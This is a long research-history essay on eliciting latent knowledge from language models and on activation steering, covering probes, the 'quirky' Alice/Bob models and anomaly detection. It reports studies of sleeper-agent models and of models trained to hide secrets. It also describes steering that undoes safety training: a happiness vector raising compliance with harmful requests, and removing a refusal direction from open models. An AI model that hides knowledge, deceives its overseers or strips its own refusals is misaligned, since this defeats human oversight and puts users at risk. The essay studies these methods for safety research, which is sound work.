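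This resembles the human simulator in the 2021 report. Alice's beliefs are also consistent, so a rule based on consistency can't separate them from the truth. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features like this, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

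In May 2023 Scott Emmons had already questioned whether the consistency rules contributed much. He pointed out that a simpler method in the original paper, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, worked almost as well, scoring 70.1% compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a different way to normalise the activations, intended to keep probes from picking out the most prominent feature.

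The DeepMind experiments did much less to weaken the case for probes in general. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of them, so the activations still contained the right answer, but it was hard to find without labels. Using labels brings back the original problem, because people can't supply correct labels for cases they don't understand.

### Quirky models

Farquhar and colleagues ended their paper by calling for better ways to test methods for eliciting knowledge. EleutherAI and the University of Washington released such a test the same month. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For example, with Bob in the prompt, a model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high,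 so it rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. The team made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

They then trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but must rely on the probe for harder ones, where the answers may be false.

Mallen and colleagues scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true from false. On hard questions, a probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 and one that followed Alice's knowledge scored 0.87. Their best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the training questions were as hard as the test questions, the method recovered 89% of the gap. Probes trained with labels needed a careful choice of layer, because on later layers they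 sometimes copied what the model was about to say.

The best method used labels. Contrast-consistent search, which needs none, recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on the easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it could in principle learn from the hard questions that people can't answer, but training it on all the questions reduced its recovery to 15%. Its probes still rarely switched to following Bob's mistakes, which Mallen and colleagues found encouraging. With one base model, switching from a single question format to a mixture of formats reduced the recovery of contrast-consistent search from 67% to zero, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

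Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that measured how much a new question's activations differed from those for Alice's easy questions. On the same scale, its best versions scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. It did worse on questions where the models hadn't properly learned Bob's mistakes, so it was probably not just detecting his name.

This is encouraging, but the detector only flags unusual activations, whereas the Center had proposed detection based on an explanation of why the model gives its normal answers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) has the same name as the Center's proposal, but it too takes many of its methods from ordinary research on statistical outliers.

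### Planted deceptions and secrets

Other researchers studied models deliberately trained to deceive. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. But the probe that Wen and colleagues tested detected planted behaviour and failed on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training. Deliberate training may leave an unusually clear trace, which would make probes look more reliable than they are.

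Experiments on models that keep secrets also use planted behaviour. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. The secret word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. The researchers could recover it by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

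In October 2025 some of the same researchers published a larger test, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, with three families of models that use a fact but deny knowing it. One model replies as though the user is a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. An auditor tries to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The user's gender is", and lets the model finish it. Prefilling doesn't require looking inside the model, so this result challenges the 2021 approach's assumption that people would need to examine a model's internal computation. But prefilling works by getting a model to say what it was trained to hide, and a future model might not be able to put what it represents into words that people understand.

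Other recent methods are closer to the reporter that the Center proposed in 2021. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside a model to reveal what the main one may be hiding. LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2026) train a separate decoder to interpret activations. *MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability tools and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. That figure means little unless we also know how often the method reports knowledge that the model doesn't have.

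### An easier problem with the same name

Burns and colleagues wrote that the Center frames eliciting latent knowledge as "a worst-case theoretical problem", while they themselves treated it as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress. Mallen and colleagues also take a practical view, arguing that a probe no more accurate than other sources of information can still be useful if it makes different mistakes.

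None of the experiments come close to the Center's worst-case standard. Researchers can check a probe's answers only on questions whose answers they already know, so they use easy facts, planted errors or planted secrets. Training on these models is also unlikely to favour a human simulator, because reading from the activations whether a sum is correct is probably simpler than working out what a person would believe about it.

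The Center made the same point in 2022. The tests it suggested included small simulated worlds in which a robber pushes a diamond off a pressure plate, but it expected a reporter trained in the ordinary way to succeed in them. Christiano wrote that existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK". He was still enthusiastic about experiments on anomaly detection, because he thought current models posed hard versions of that problem.

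So a success such as the 75% recovery is useful evidence about present models, but little evidence about whether a worst-case solution exists. Failures can be more informative. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues is much like a move by the breaker in the Center's game, since it describes a bad probe that passes training, but they also found such probes in a real model. If a method fails even on film reviews, there is little reason to trust it with a superhuman system.

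### How much came from the contest

Researchers would very likely have looked for truth in activations even without the contest. Probes are older than the latent knowledge report, and Farquhar and colleagues trace them to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. They also cite five papers from 2023 on probes trained with labels, whose titles mention lying, truth and representation engineering but not latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues present their work mainly as a response to training methods that reward falsehoods, and discuss the Center's report briefly under related work.

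The connection is much stronger in other cases. Mallen and colleagues state that their paper extends the approach of the 2021 report, and cite Christiano's work on anomaly detection. Some of the same people were also involved. Vikrant Varma, one of the three lead authors of the DeepMind critique, had submitted a contest entry with Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar. Sam Marks, one of the winners, appears to be the Samuel Marks who co-wrote a 2023 paper on how language models represent truth and later worked on secret knowledge at Anthropic. Burns thanked Christiano and Barnes for discussions about the long-term impact of his work. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had helped run, supported both Burns and the quirky models project.

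These links show that the contest and the report reached people who did important experiments, but those people might have done them anyway. The release of open models also helped. A probe needs access to a model's activations, which companies don't normally give outsiders, but Mallen and colleagues could use Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral, which all became freely available in 2023.

The contest's clearest contribution was probably the term "latent knowledge", which gave researchers a shared name for the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. Experimenters have kept using the term longer than the Alignment Research Center has. In June 2026 the Center described its work as research on "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior", and its 2026 overview doesn't include eliciting latent knowledge among the five ingredients of its plan. Yet this research grew directly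 out of the attempt to solve the latent knowledge problem, and the random-network algorithms are an improved version of a method from the 2022 paper on independence.

The experimental work has changed names too. Cywiński and colleagues put "latent knowledge" in the title of their Taboo paper in May 2025 and "secret knowledge" in the title of its successor five months later. *MechELK* still used the old abbreviation, "ELK", in May 2026. A search for "ELK" would therefore find papers on probes that don't try to solve the worst case, and miss much of the research that still does.

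## How activation steering became popular in 2023

Activation steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes only read them. In 2023 several groups showed that steering could make a language model more truthful, more likely to accept correction, or more likely to talk about a chosen topic, such as weddings.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

Suppose developers want a chatbot to flatter its users less. They write pairs of texts that differ only in flattery, such as the same question followed once by a flattering answer and once by an honest one. They run the model on every text, record the activations at one chosen layer, subtract the honest activations from the flattering ones, and average the differences:

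v = (1/n) × Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here n is the number of pairs, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two texts in pair i, and a(x) stands for the activations at the chosen layer. The result, v, is the steering vector. When a user later asks a question, the developers add a multiple of v, and the remaining layers continue from the altered numbers:

a′ = a + c × v

A positive c should produce more flattery and a negative c less. The model's weights stay the same, so the developers can change c or switch the steering off at any time.

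Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word, but an invented example with two shows the arithmetic.

| Question | Flattering answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About food | (4, 6) | (1, 5) | (3, 1) |
| About politics | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Average | (4.5, 3.5) | (1.5, 3.5) | (3, 0) |

The steering vector is (3, 0). Suppose the later layers produce flattery whenever the first number is above 3. A new question gives activations of (2, 4), so the model answers honestly. Adding the steering vector with c = 1 changes the activations to (5, 4), and the model flatters the user. With c = −1 they become (−1, 4), which moves the model further from flattery. With c = 10 they become (32, 4), which is far from anything the later layers received in training, so the text will probably be nonsense.

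The example also shows why averaging over many pairs helps. The food question alone would give the vector (3, 1), which also raises the second number. If that number represents the topic, the model would start talking about food more.

### Concepts as directions

Adding the same vector to every input makes sense only if the vector represents roughly the same thing wherever the activations start. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and moving further in that direction gives more of the concept. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a formal version by Kiho Park and colleagues, in which adding a positive multiple of an attribute's direction to the model's current state must make that attribute more probable.

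The idea behind activation steering is older than large language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on lists of numbers representing words could solve some analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result near "queen". Researchers working on image generators later found a direction that made generated faces smile. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites evidence that language models have directions for place, time and truth.

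A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, which seems too few for everything a model represents, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model could store this way can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points out that such features interfere with each other, so a push along one direction also moves the model slightly along others. Some features don't fit on a line at all, such as the days of the week, which repeat and so fit a circle better.

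Successful steering is evidence for the linear representation hypothesis because it shows that a direction has the expected effect. It doesn't show that the direction contains everything the model represents about the concept. Researchers in 2023 were also relying on a hypothesis that nobody had fully defined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) still concluded that it was a family of hypotheses rather than one.

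### Steering vectors in 2022

Most of the method existed a year before it became popular. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used the smallest, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They searched, through many small adjustments, for a vector that would make the model write exactly a chosen sentence. Vectors added at the sixth or seventh of the model's 12 layers reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring over 99 out of 100 for matching text. Vectors added before the first layer scored 34, and those added after the last scored 7. The researchers suspected that the earliest stage holds only low-level information about words, and that too little computation remains after the last layer to use the change.

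They then separately averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added multiples of the difference to the vectors for new sentences. With a multiplier of 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." At 1.5, the model got stuck repeating that the taste was bitter. The method did about as well as several systems designed to change the sentiment of text, but clearly worse than the best ones.

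The 2022 paper already used the term "steering vector", the difference of averages and the multiplier. But its method needed a separate search for every sentence, and the researchers presented it as a way to control text generation, without mentioning alignment.

### Making models more truthful

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) at Harvard tried steering a model to be more truthful, a goal alignment researchers already cared about. They used TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that scholars once thought the Earth was flat. They trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then shifted the activations of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes while the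 model wrote its answers.

Li and colleagues drew partly on research on latent knowledge. They cite Burns's contrast-consistent search as a model for their approach, and they tested its direction alongside others. Steering LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, along that direction raised its score from 30.5% to 33.4%. The probes' own directions raised it to 34.8%, and the difference between average activations for true and false answers raised it most, to 42.3%. A second probe, restricted to a direction at right angles to the first, still did better than chance, so the model seemed to represent truth along more than one direction.

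The best-known result came from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Steering raised its score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" every time. Stronger steering did produce more such replies.

The gain is large, but Li and colleagues took the directions from labelled answers to other questions in the same test. When they applied these directions unchanged to three other sets of questions, accuracy rose by only 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Prompting worked better than steering when 5% of the TruthfulQA questions were available as examples. LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% with steering, 49.5% with examples in the prompt, and 51.4% with both.

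### Love minus hate

Alexander Turner and several collaborators had meanwhile been publishing experiments on the AI Alignment Forum. In one, they added a "top-right vector" to a maze-solving network, which then headed for the top right corner. They then applied the idea to GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and described the work in August in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023).

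Their method, activation addition, can use a single pair of prompts, sometimes just one word each. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

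Another vector made the model bring up weddings. Adding it at the most effective layer raised the share of texts containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The steered model also got better at predicting sentences about weddings from the web, and predicted other sentences about as well as before. This helped rule out the possibility that the vector had changed the model's word choice simply by damaging the model.

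Anyone can quickly see that these demonstrations work, but getting a model to talk about weddings falls far short of making it honest. The current version of the paper also reports that steering made LLaMA 3's text slightly less toxic, but Meta released that model in 2024, so the result can't explain the interest in 2023.

### What representation engineering added

In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented the broadest set of steering experiments up to then, mostly on Llama 2 Chat, Meta's new chatbot models. It reported that steering for honesty improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. The paper also reported how much of that gain came from the basic formula.

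| Method | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| One fixed vector for every question | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New vector computed for each question | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Extra weights trained to imitate steering | 42.3% | 47.5% |

A fixed vector, the closest equivalent to the formula above, improved the larger model by 6.5 points and the smaller one by 3.1. The 18.1-point gain came from running every question with two extra prompts, one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful answer, and adding the difference. This takes more than three times the computation. The extra weights produced a smaller gain but avoided nearly all of the added computation.

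These results are more convincing than Li's in one respect, because Zou and colleagues obtained their fixed vectors from ordinary instructions, not from TruthfulQA. But the two sets of scores are not comparable. Zou and colleagues counted how often the model ranked the true answer first in a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. On a similar measure, Li's method raised LLaMA-7B's score only from 25.7% to 25.9% in the comparison with prompting.

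Zou and colleagues also steered emotions, bias, and the recitation of memorised text. Adding a happiness vector to the larger Llama model raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%. In another experiment, the open chatbot Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful requests that included nonsense phrases an automated attack had found for getting past its safety training. Steering that amplified Vicuna's internal representation of whether a request was harmful raised the refusal rate to 83%, but lowered its compliance with harmless requests from 98% to 92%.

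In a less dramatic experiment that was more informative about the method, the team compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, was the most accurate at telling which of two situations was better, but adding its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between averages worked well for both. A direction that is accurate for detecting a concept may therefore be useless for controlling it, so researchers have to test the two uses separately.

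### A name and a rival

Turner and colleagues had already called changing activations "activation engineering". Zou and colleagues introduced "representation engineering" as a broader term that also covered reading concepts from activations and training a model's internal representations. They described it as an "emerging area" and hoped their paper would encourage more work on it.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" defined its area by contrast with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up by working out what individual neurons and small circuits do. Representation engineering would instead work from the top down, starting with concepts such as honesty and looking for them in the activity of many neurons at once. The paper compared the two approaches to rival schools in neuroscience and described representation engineering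 as "not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry."

Zou and colleagues contrasted their top-down approach with circuit analysis, which they said takes a lot of manual work. They also pointed out that some networks keep functioning after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain if everything depends on particular connections. But their steering experiments could not show that the top-down approach was better, because they compared methods with each other and with prompting, not with circuit analysis. Zou and colleagues thought that researchers should pursue both approaches.

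The contrast made steering part of a larger debate. Newcomers also had an obvious way to contribute, by choosing a concept the paper had not covered and following the same steps. The name lasted, and a 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, uses it for the whole field and keeps Zou's division into reading and control.

### Seven behaviours and a system prompt

In December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which used the version closest to the formula at the start. Nina Panickssery, then publishing as Nina Rimsky, had already written forum posts about steering models away from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Turner was a co-author, but the team considered his earlier method unreliable across behaviours and prompts, and noted that it had only been tried on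 GPT-2-XL.

They replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The vector is the average difference in activations at that letter between the two versions. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat and compared steering to using a system prompt, an instruction developers place before the conversation. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

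| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | System prompt only | System prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

For the first three behaviours, the vector and the prompt together had a larger effect than either alone. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score, which it was meant to raise. The model's general knowledge score changed little in most cases, although some vectors lowered it by up to six points out of 63.

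Each score comes from 50 new questions in the same format as those used to make the vector, so the team also asked the smaller model to answer in its own words and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the score in this test, but the effect of ordinary training on the multiple-choice questions did not carry over to written replies. Training had a stronger effect than steering on whether the model accepted correction.

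### Which gains came first

Researchers had measured gains from steering by the time Zou and colleagues named the field, unlike in the earlier surge of interest around the latent knowledge contest. But the tests were narrow, and most of the gains came in settings similar to the data used to compute the steering vectors.

| Work | Main test | Who made the test | Where the vector came from |
|---|---|---|---|
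| Subramani and colleagues, May 2022 | Yelp reviews | Other researchers | Other sentences from the same reviews |
| Li and colleagues, June 2023 | TruthfulQA | Other researchers | Other questions in the same test |
| Turner and colleagues, August 2023 | Texts about weddings | The team, using public web text | Prompts about weddings |
| Zou and colleagues, October 2023 | TruthfulQA | Other researchers | General instructions |
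| Panickssery and colleagues, December 2023 | Multiple-choice questions about behaviour | Mostly Anthropic | Other questions in the same format |

Zou and colleagues also relied on tests that some of them had helped create. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, had worked on the ETHICS questions about morality and the MACHIAVELLI text games, and Zou had helped develop the automated attack on chatbots. This is normal in a young field and doesn't make the results wrong, but independent tests would have been stronger evidence. Researchers ran more demanding tests from 2024 onwards.

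### Why people took it up

The results justified some interest but don't fully explain it. Putting a few examples in the prompt was a better way to get truthful answers from LLaMA-7B. But steering, unlike prompting, seemed to give evidence of what the model represented internally. It was also easy to demonstrate, since readers could see without statistics that a sentence beginning "I hate you because" had turned into a declaration of love.

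Activation steering was easy to try because it took little computation. Subramani's method needed a separate search for every sentence, whereas activation addition needs only two runs of the model to produce a vector. Panickssery and colleagues could produce their vectors in under five minutes on one graphics processor. A student or an independent researcher could therefore test an idea in an afternoon. Turner and one of his six coauthors on the activation addition paper were independent researchers at the time.

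Steering, like probing, depends on open models. The first striking demonstrations did not need a new one, since both Subramani and Turner used GPT-2, which had been public since 2019. New models mattered more for later work, because studying refusal or flattery requires a chatbot, and Llama 2 Chat gave outside researchers a capable one in 2023.

Mentoring also played some part. One of Turner's co-authors was at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, and Panickssery and colleagues thanked its staff for their support. A method that needs little compute and works on open models suits a project lasting a few months. These two papers don't show how many other MATS participants chose steering, or whether those participants would have found steering without the programme.

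*Representation Engineering* had 21 authors. Eleven belonged to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and others came from well-known universities, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new name from the effect of the people behind it. Neither can have started the interest in steering, since Li's paper, Turner's paper and Panickssery's first posts all came earlier, but they could have brought in academics who didn't read alignment forums.

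Comparing Subramani's work with Turner's is the best way to see how interest in activation steering began. Both used a version of GPT-2, and neither had a famous laboratory promoting the work to alignment researchers. Turner's method needed less computation, his examples were more memorable, and he published them where alignment researchers would see them. But his work also appeared a year later, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when many more people were looking for ways to control language models. That timing may explain part of his advantage.

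## Tests and uses of activation steering since 2024

Most of the 2023 experiments reported average effects. A vector that makes a chatbot more willing to accept correction on average can still make it less willing on many individual questions, and before 2024 nobody had published figures on how often that happens. Researchers then began to measure it and to compare steering with telling the model what to do.

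### Questions on which steering backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied Panickssery's method, originally tested on seven behaviours, to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model had written most of these sets to examine other models' personalities and behaviour. The team steered the smaller Llama 2 Chat model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat.

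For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the seven values and called its slope the question's steerability. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

Suppose that steering has a slope of 3 on six of ten questions and −2 on the other four. The average slope is 1, so a paper that reports only the average would present the vector as working, even though it makes the model worse on 40% of the questions.

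Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, for every behaviour. In several sets of questions, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half. Panickssery and colleagues had, on average, raised a larger model's preference for immediate reward, but Tan and colleagues found that the questions for this behaviour fell into two separate clusters. Steering barely changed some other behaviours.

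Part of the variation came from the answer letters rather than the behaviour. The team had used the usual remedy for this kind of bias, making "A" the behaviour's answer in half the questions and "B" in the other half, so that the vector could not simply encode a letter. Steering still worked better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between sets. It was B for accepting correction and A for a set about the model's awareness of being a language model.

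The results were better for vectors that worked in the first place. When the team added instructions encouraging or discouraging a behaviour, the sets that had responded well to steering usually still did. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the sets stayed in exactly the same order. Transfer also tended, though only weakly, to be better when the instructions barely changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is unhelpful for developers, who mostly want steering to produce behaviour a model doesn't already show.

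The two models also largely agreed on which behaviours were steerable, so the questions used to make a vector seemed to matter more than the model. This raised hopes that better questions would make better vectors. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer already filled in. The tests used the smaller Llama 2 Chat model and 36 question sets of the same kind, with 250 questions to make each vector and 500 to test it.

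All seven ways worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering backfired on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. Vectors made from the same questions with different prompts often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). The vectors still worked about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has a single direction.

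Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger, with fewer reversals, when the differences in a set of examples pointed in similar directions. In the earlier flattery example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which points roughly the same way as both. If the second had been (−2, 3), the average would have been (0.5, 2), which matches neither closely. Sets in which the activations for the two kinds of answer barely overlapped along the vector also produced stronger steering and fewer reversals. Developers can therefore check their data before they steer a model, although the evidence comes from one small model and multiple-choice questions.

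### Steering compared with a prompt

Neither of these studies tested whether steering is better than the alternatives. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) at Stanford did in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. The steered model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests.

Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for responding to the request, and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An answer that rambles about the bridge and ignores the request therefore scores 0.

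They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The table averages the steering scores over the two layers they tested in each model.

| Method | How it works | Steering, 2 billion parameters | Steering, 9 billion parameters | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
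| LoReFT | Trained edits to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| LoRA | A small set of trained extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | A steering vector trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference between averages | The basic steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature found without labels | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Probe | A classifier's direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

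The basic steering vector detected concepts as well as any method but was far worse than prompting at introducing them. The probe was even worse at steering. Zou and colleagues had seen the same gap between detection and steering in 2023. Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, but steering did not. If that pattern continued, steering would be least competitive in the most capable models, but two model sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

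Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They need no labelled examples, so researchers hoped they would provide thousands of ready-made steering directions. In AxBench, however, they did worse than simply subtracting one average activation from another.

The comparison favours prompting in some ways. Chatbots are trained to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy one. AxBench does not test whether an instruction would make a model more honest. A different language model wrote the examples that contained each concept, while Gemma wrote those without it. The difference between their averages may therefore include a difference in writing style, which would make the basic vector perform worse than it could. LoReFT, whose scores were closest to those of prompting,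 also edits activations, though Wu and colleagues classed it as fine-tuning. The result therefore counts more against simple vectors than against editing activations in general.

### Why the early tests looked better

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of more than 130 papers by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, counted the published comparisons of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Steering did better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. It did better than fine-tuning in 18, worse in 5 and equally well in 3. Taken at face value, these figures contradict AxBench, but most of them come from papers that introduced a steering method, and Wehner and colleagues warn that this biases the count.

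Papers that propose a steering method rarely show the concepts it can't control, which biases the published results in the method's favor. Neutral evaluations often find such concepts. Most papers also test a steering vector on data similar to the data used to create it, and many compare a new method only with early ones that others have since surpassed. One consequence is that several groups reported controlling sycophancy, but others failed to reproduce the result.

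Multiple-choice tests also overstated how well steering works. A vector that shifts a model's preference between two answer letters may have little effect when the model writes a page. Wehner and colleagues found little evidence that steering controls long answers or extended conversations. Steering several concepts at once tends to weaken the effect on each.

The side effects of steering were easy to miss too, because only 35% of the papers reported how it affected the model's general abilities. Wehner and colleagues consider the loss of ability fairly small in most cases. But Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues found in 2024 that steering sometimes worsened a chatbot's answers to hard questions about as much as halving the computation used to train it. In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the request. Side effects can also be specific. Researchers at Anthropic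 found that steering a feature for gender bias awareness could increase age bias.

A shared benchmark would have revealed much of this sooner. Wehner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no benchmark covered the field comprehensively. They thought even AxBench was too narrow because all its concepts were concrete topics. In July 2026, Li, Bai and colleagues observed in *RepBench* that most methods were still being evaluated on data made for a particular paper. They assembled 44,387 texts from 337 public datasets, covering 94 concepts and behaviours.

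One of their experiments helps explain the earlier failures. For each of 16 concepts, they tried to match its activations in one benchmark with its activations in another. The correct match ranked first 21% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they pooled three benchmarks on each side, this rose to 34%, and all 12 models they tested improved. A direction computed from a single dataset evidently contains a lot of information about that dataset, which is another reason vectors look best on the data they came from.

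### Better vectors and the limits of prompting

Some researchers responded by improving the vectors. In AxBench itself, Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains the vector rather than only subtracting averages. The training adjusts the vector both to make the steered model more likely to write the desired answers and to detect the concept. ReFT-r1 more than doubled the basic vector's score and, at one layer of the smaller model, came within 0.07 points of prompting.

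Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defended sparse autoencoders. They suspected that the features were better than their labels, which a language model had written, so they relabelled the features with the tags that people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. For several forums, features labelled this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

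AxBench required each method to handle a given list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched pairs of features and labels, so their test wasn't quite the same. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels. But the gap between steering and prompting narrowed most on the score for including the concept, which suggests that poor labels had been part of the problem. A developer who wants to control a concept that no feature matches well would still need another method.

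Part of the case for steering used to be that it saved computation, because a vector takes up no space in the prompt. Zhengxuan Wu, one of the two lead researchers on AxBench, rejected that argument in a 2025 blog post, *On representation steering*. A steering prompt of 400 tokens, or word fragments, adds well under 1% to the computation once a conversation runs to several thousand tokens. He wrote that newer steering methods had narrowed the gap with prompting but still lagged behind it.

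Wu did find one situation where prompting is a poor substitute for steering. If a developer uses the prompt to forbid a model from discussing a topic, a user can write a message that persuades the model to ignore the instruction. A vector that suppresses the topic isn't part of the conversation, so the user has no instruction to argue against. According to Wu's post, a method called Reference-free Preference Steering resisted attacks of this kind that defeated prompting. This claim is narrower than those of 2023 but more useful for safety, since people who misuse a model have good reason to attack its instructions.

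Steering and prompting can also work together. In all four papers in the survey that combined steering with another method, the combination gave more control than either method alone. This matches what Panickssery and colleagues had found for three of the behaviours they tested.

### Steering as an experiment on the model

Researchers can also use steering to find out what a representation does. A probe may detect that a text is about baseball from activations that the model never uses. If researchers change the activations that a probe reads and the model starts writing about baseball, they have evidence that the representation affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering mainly for this, and call it "controlled damage" to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product but still informative in research.

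In the best-known example, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Panickssery, reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chatbot's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Outsiders can use such a direction to make an open model comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have used it defensively, removing the direction during safety training so that the model has to learn a more robust way of refusing.

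A successful intervention does not prove that researchers have found where or how a model represents a concept. Wehner and colleagues cite experiments in which optimised edits at random places in a network changed the output as effectively as edits where researchers thought the concept was stored. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found 800 vectors, at right angles to one another, that each made a model write code. Researchers who had found only one of them could easily have mistaken it for the model's representation of coding.

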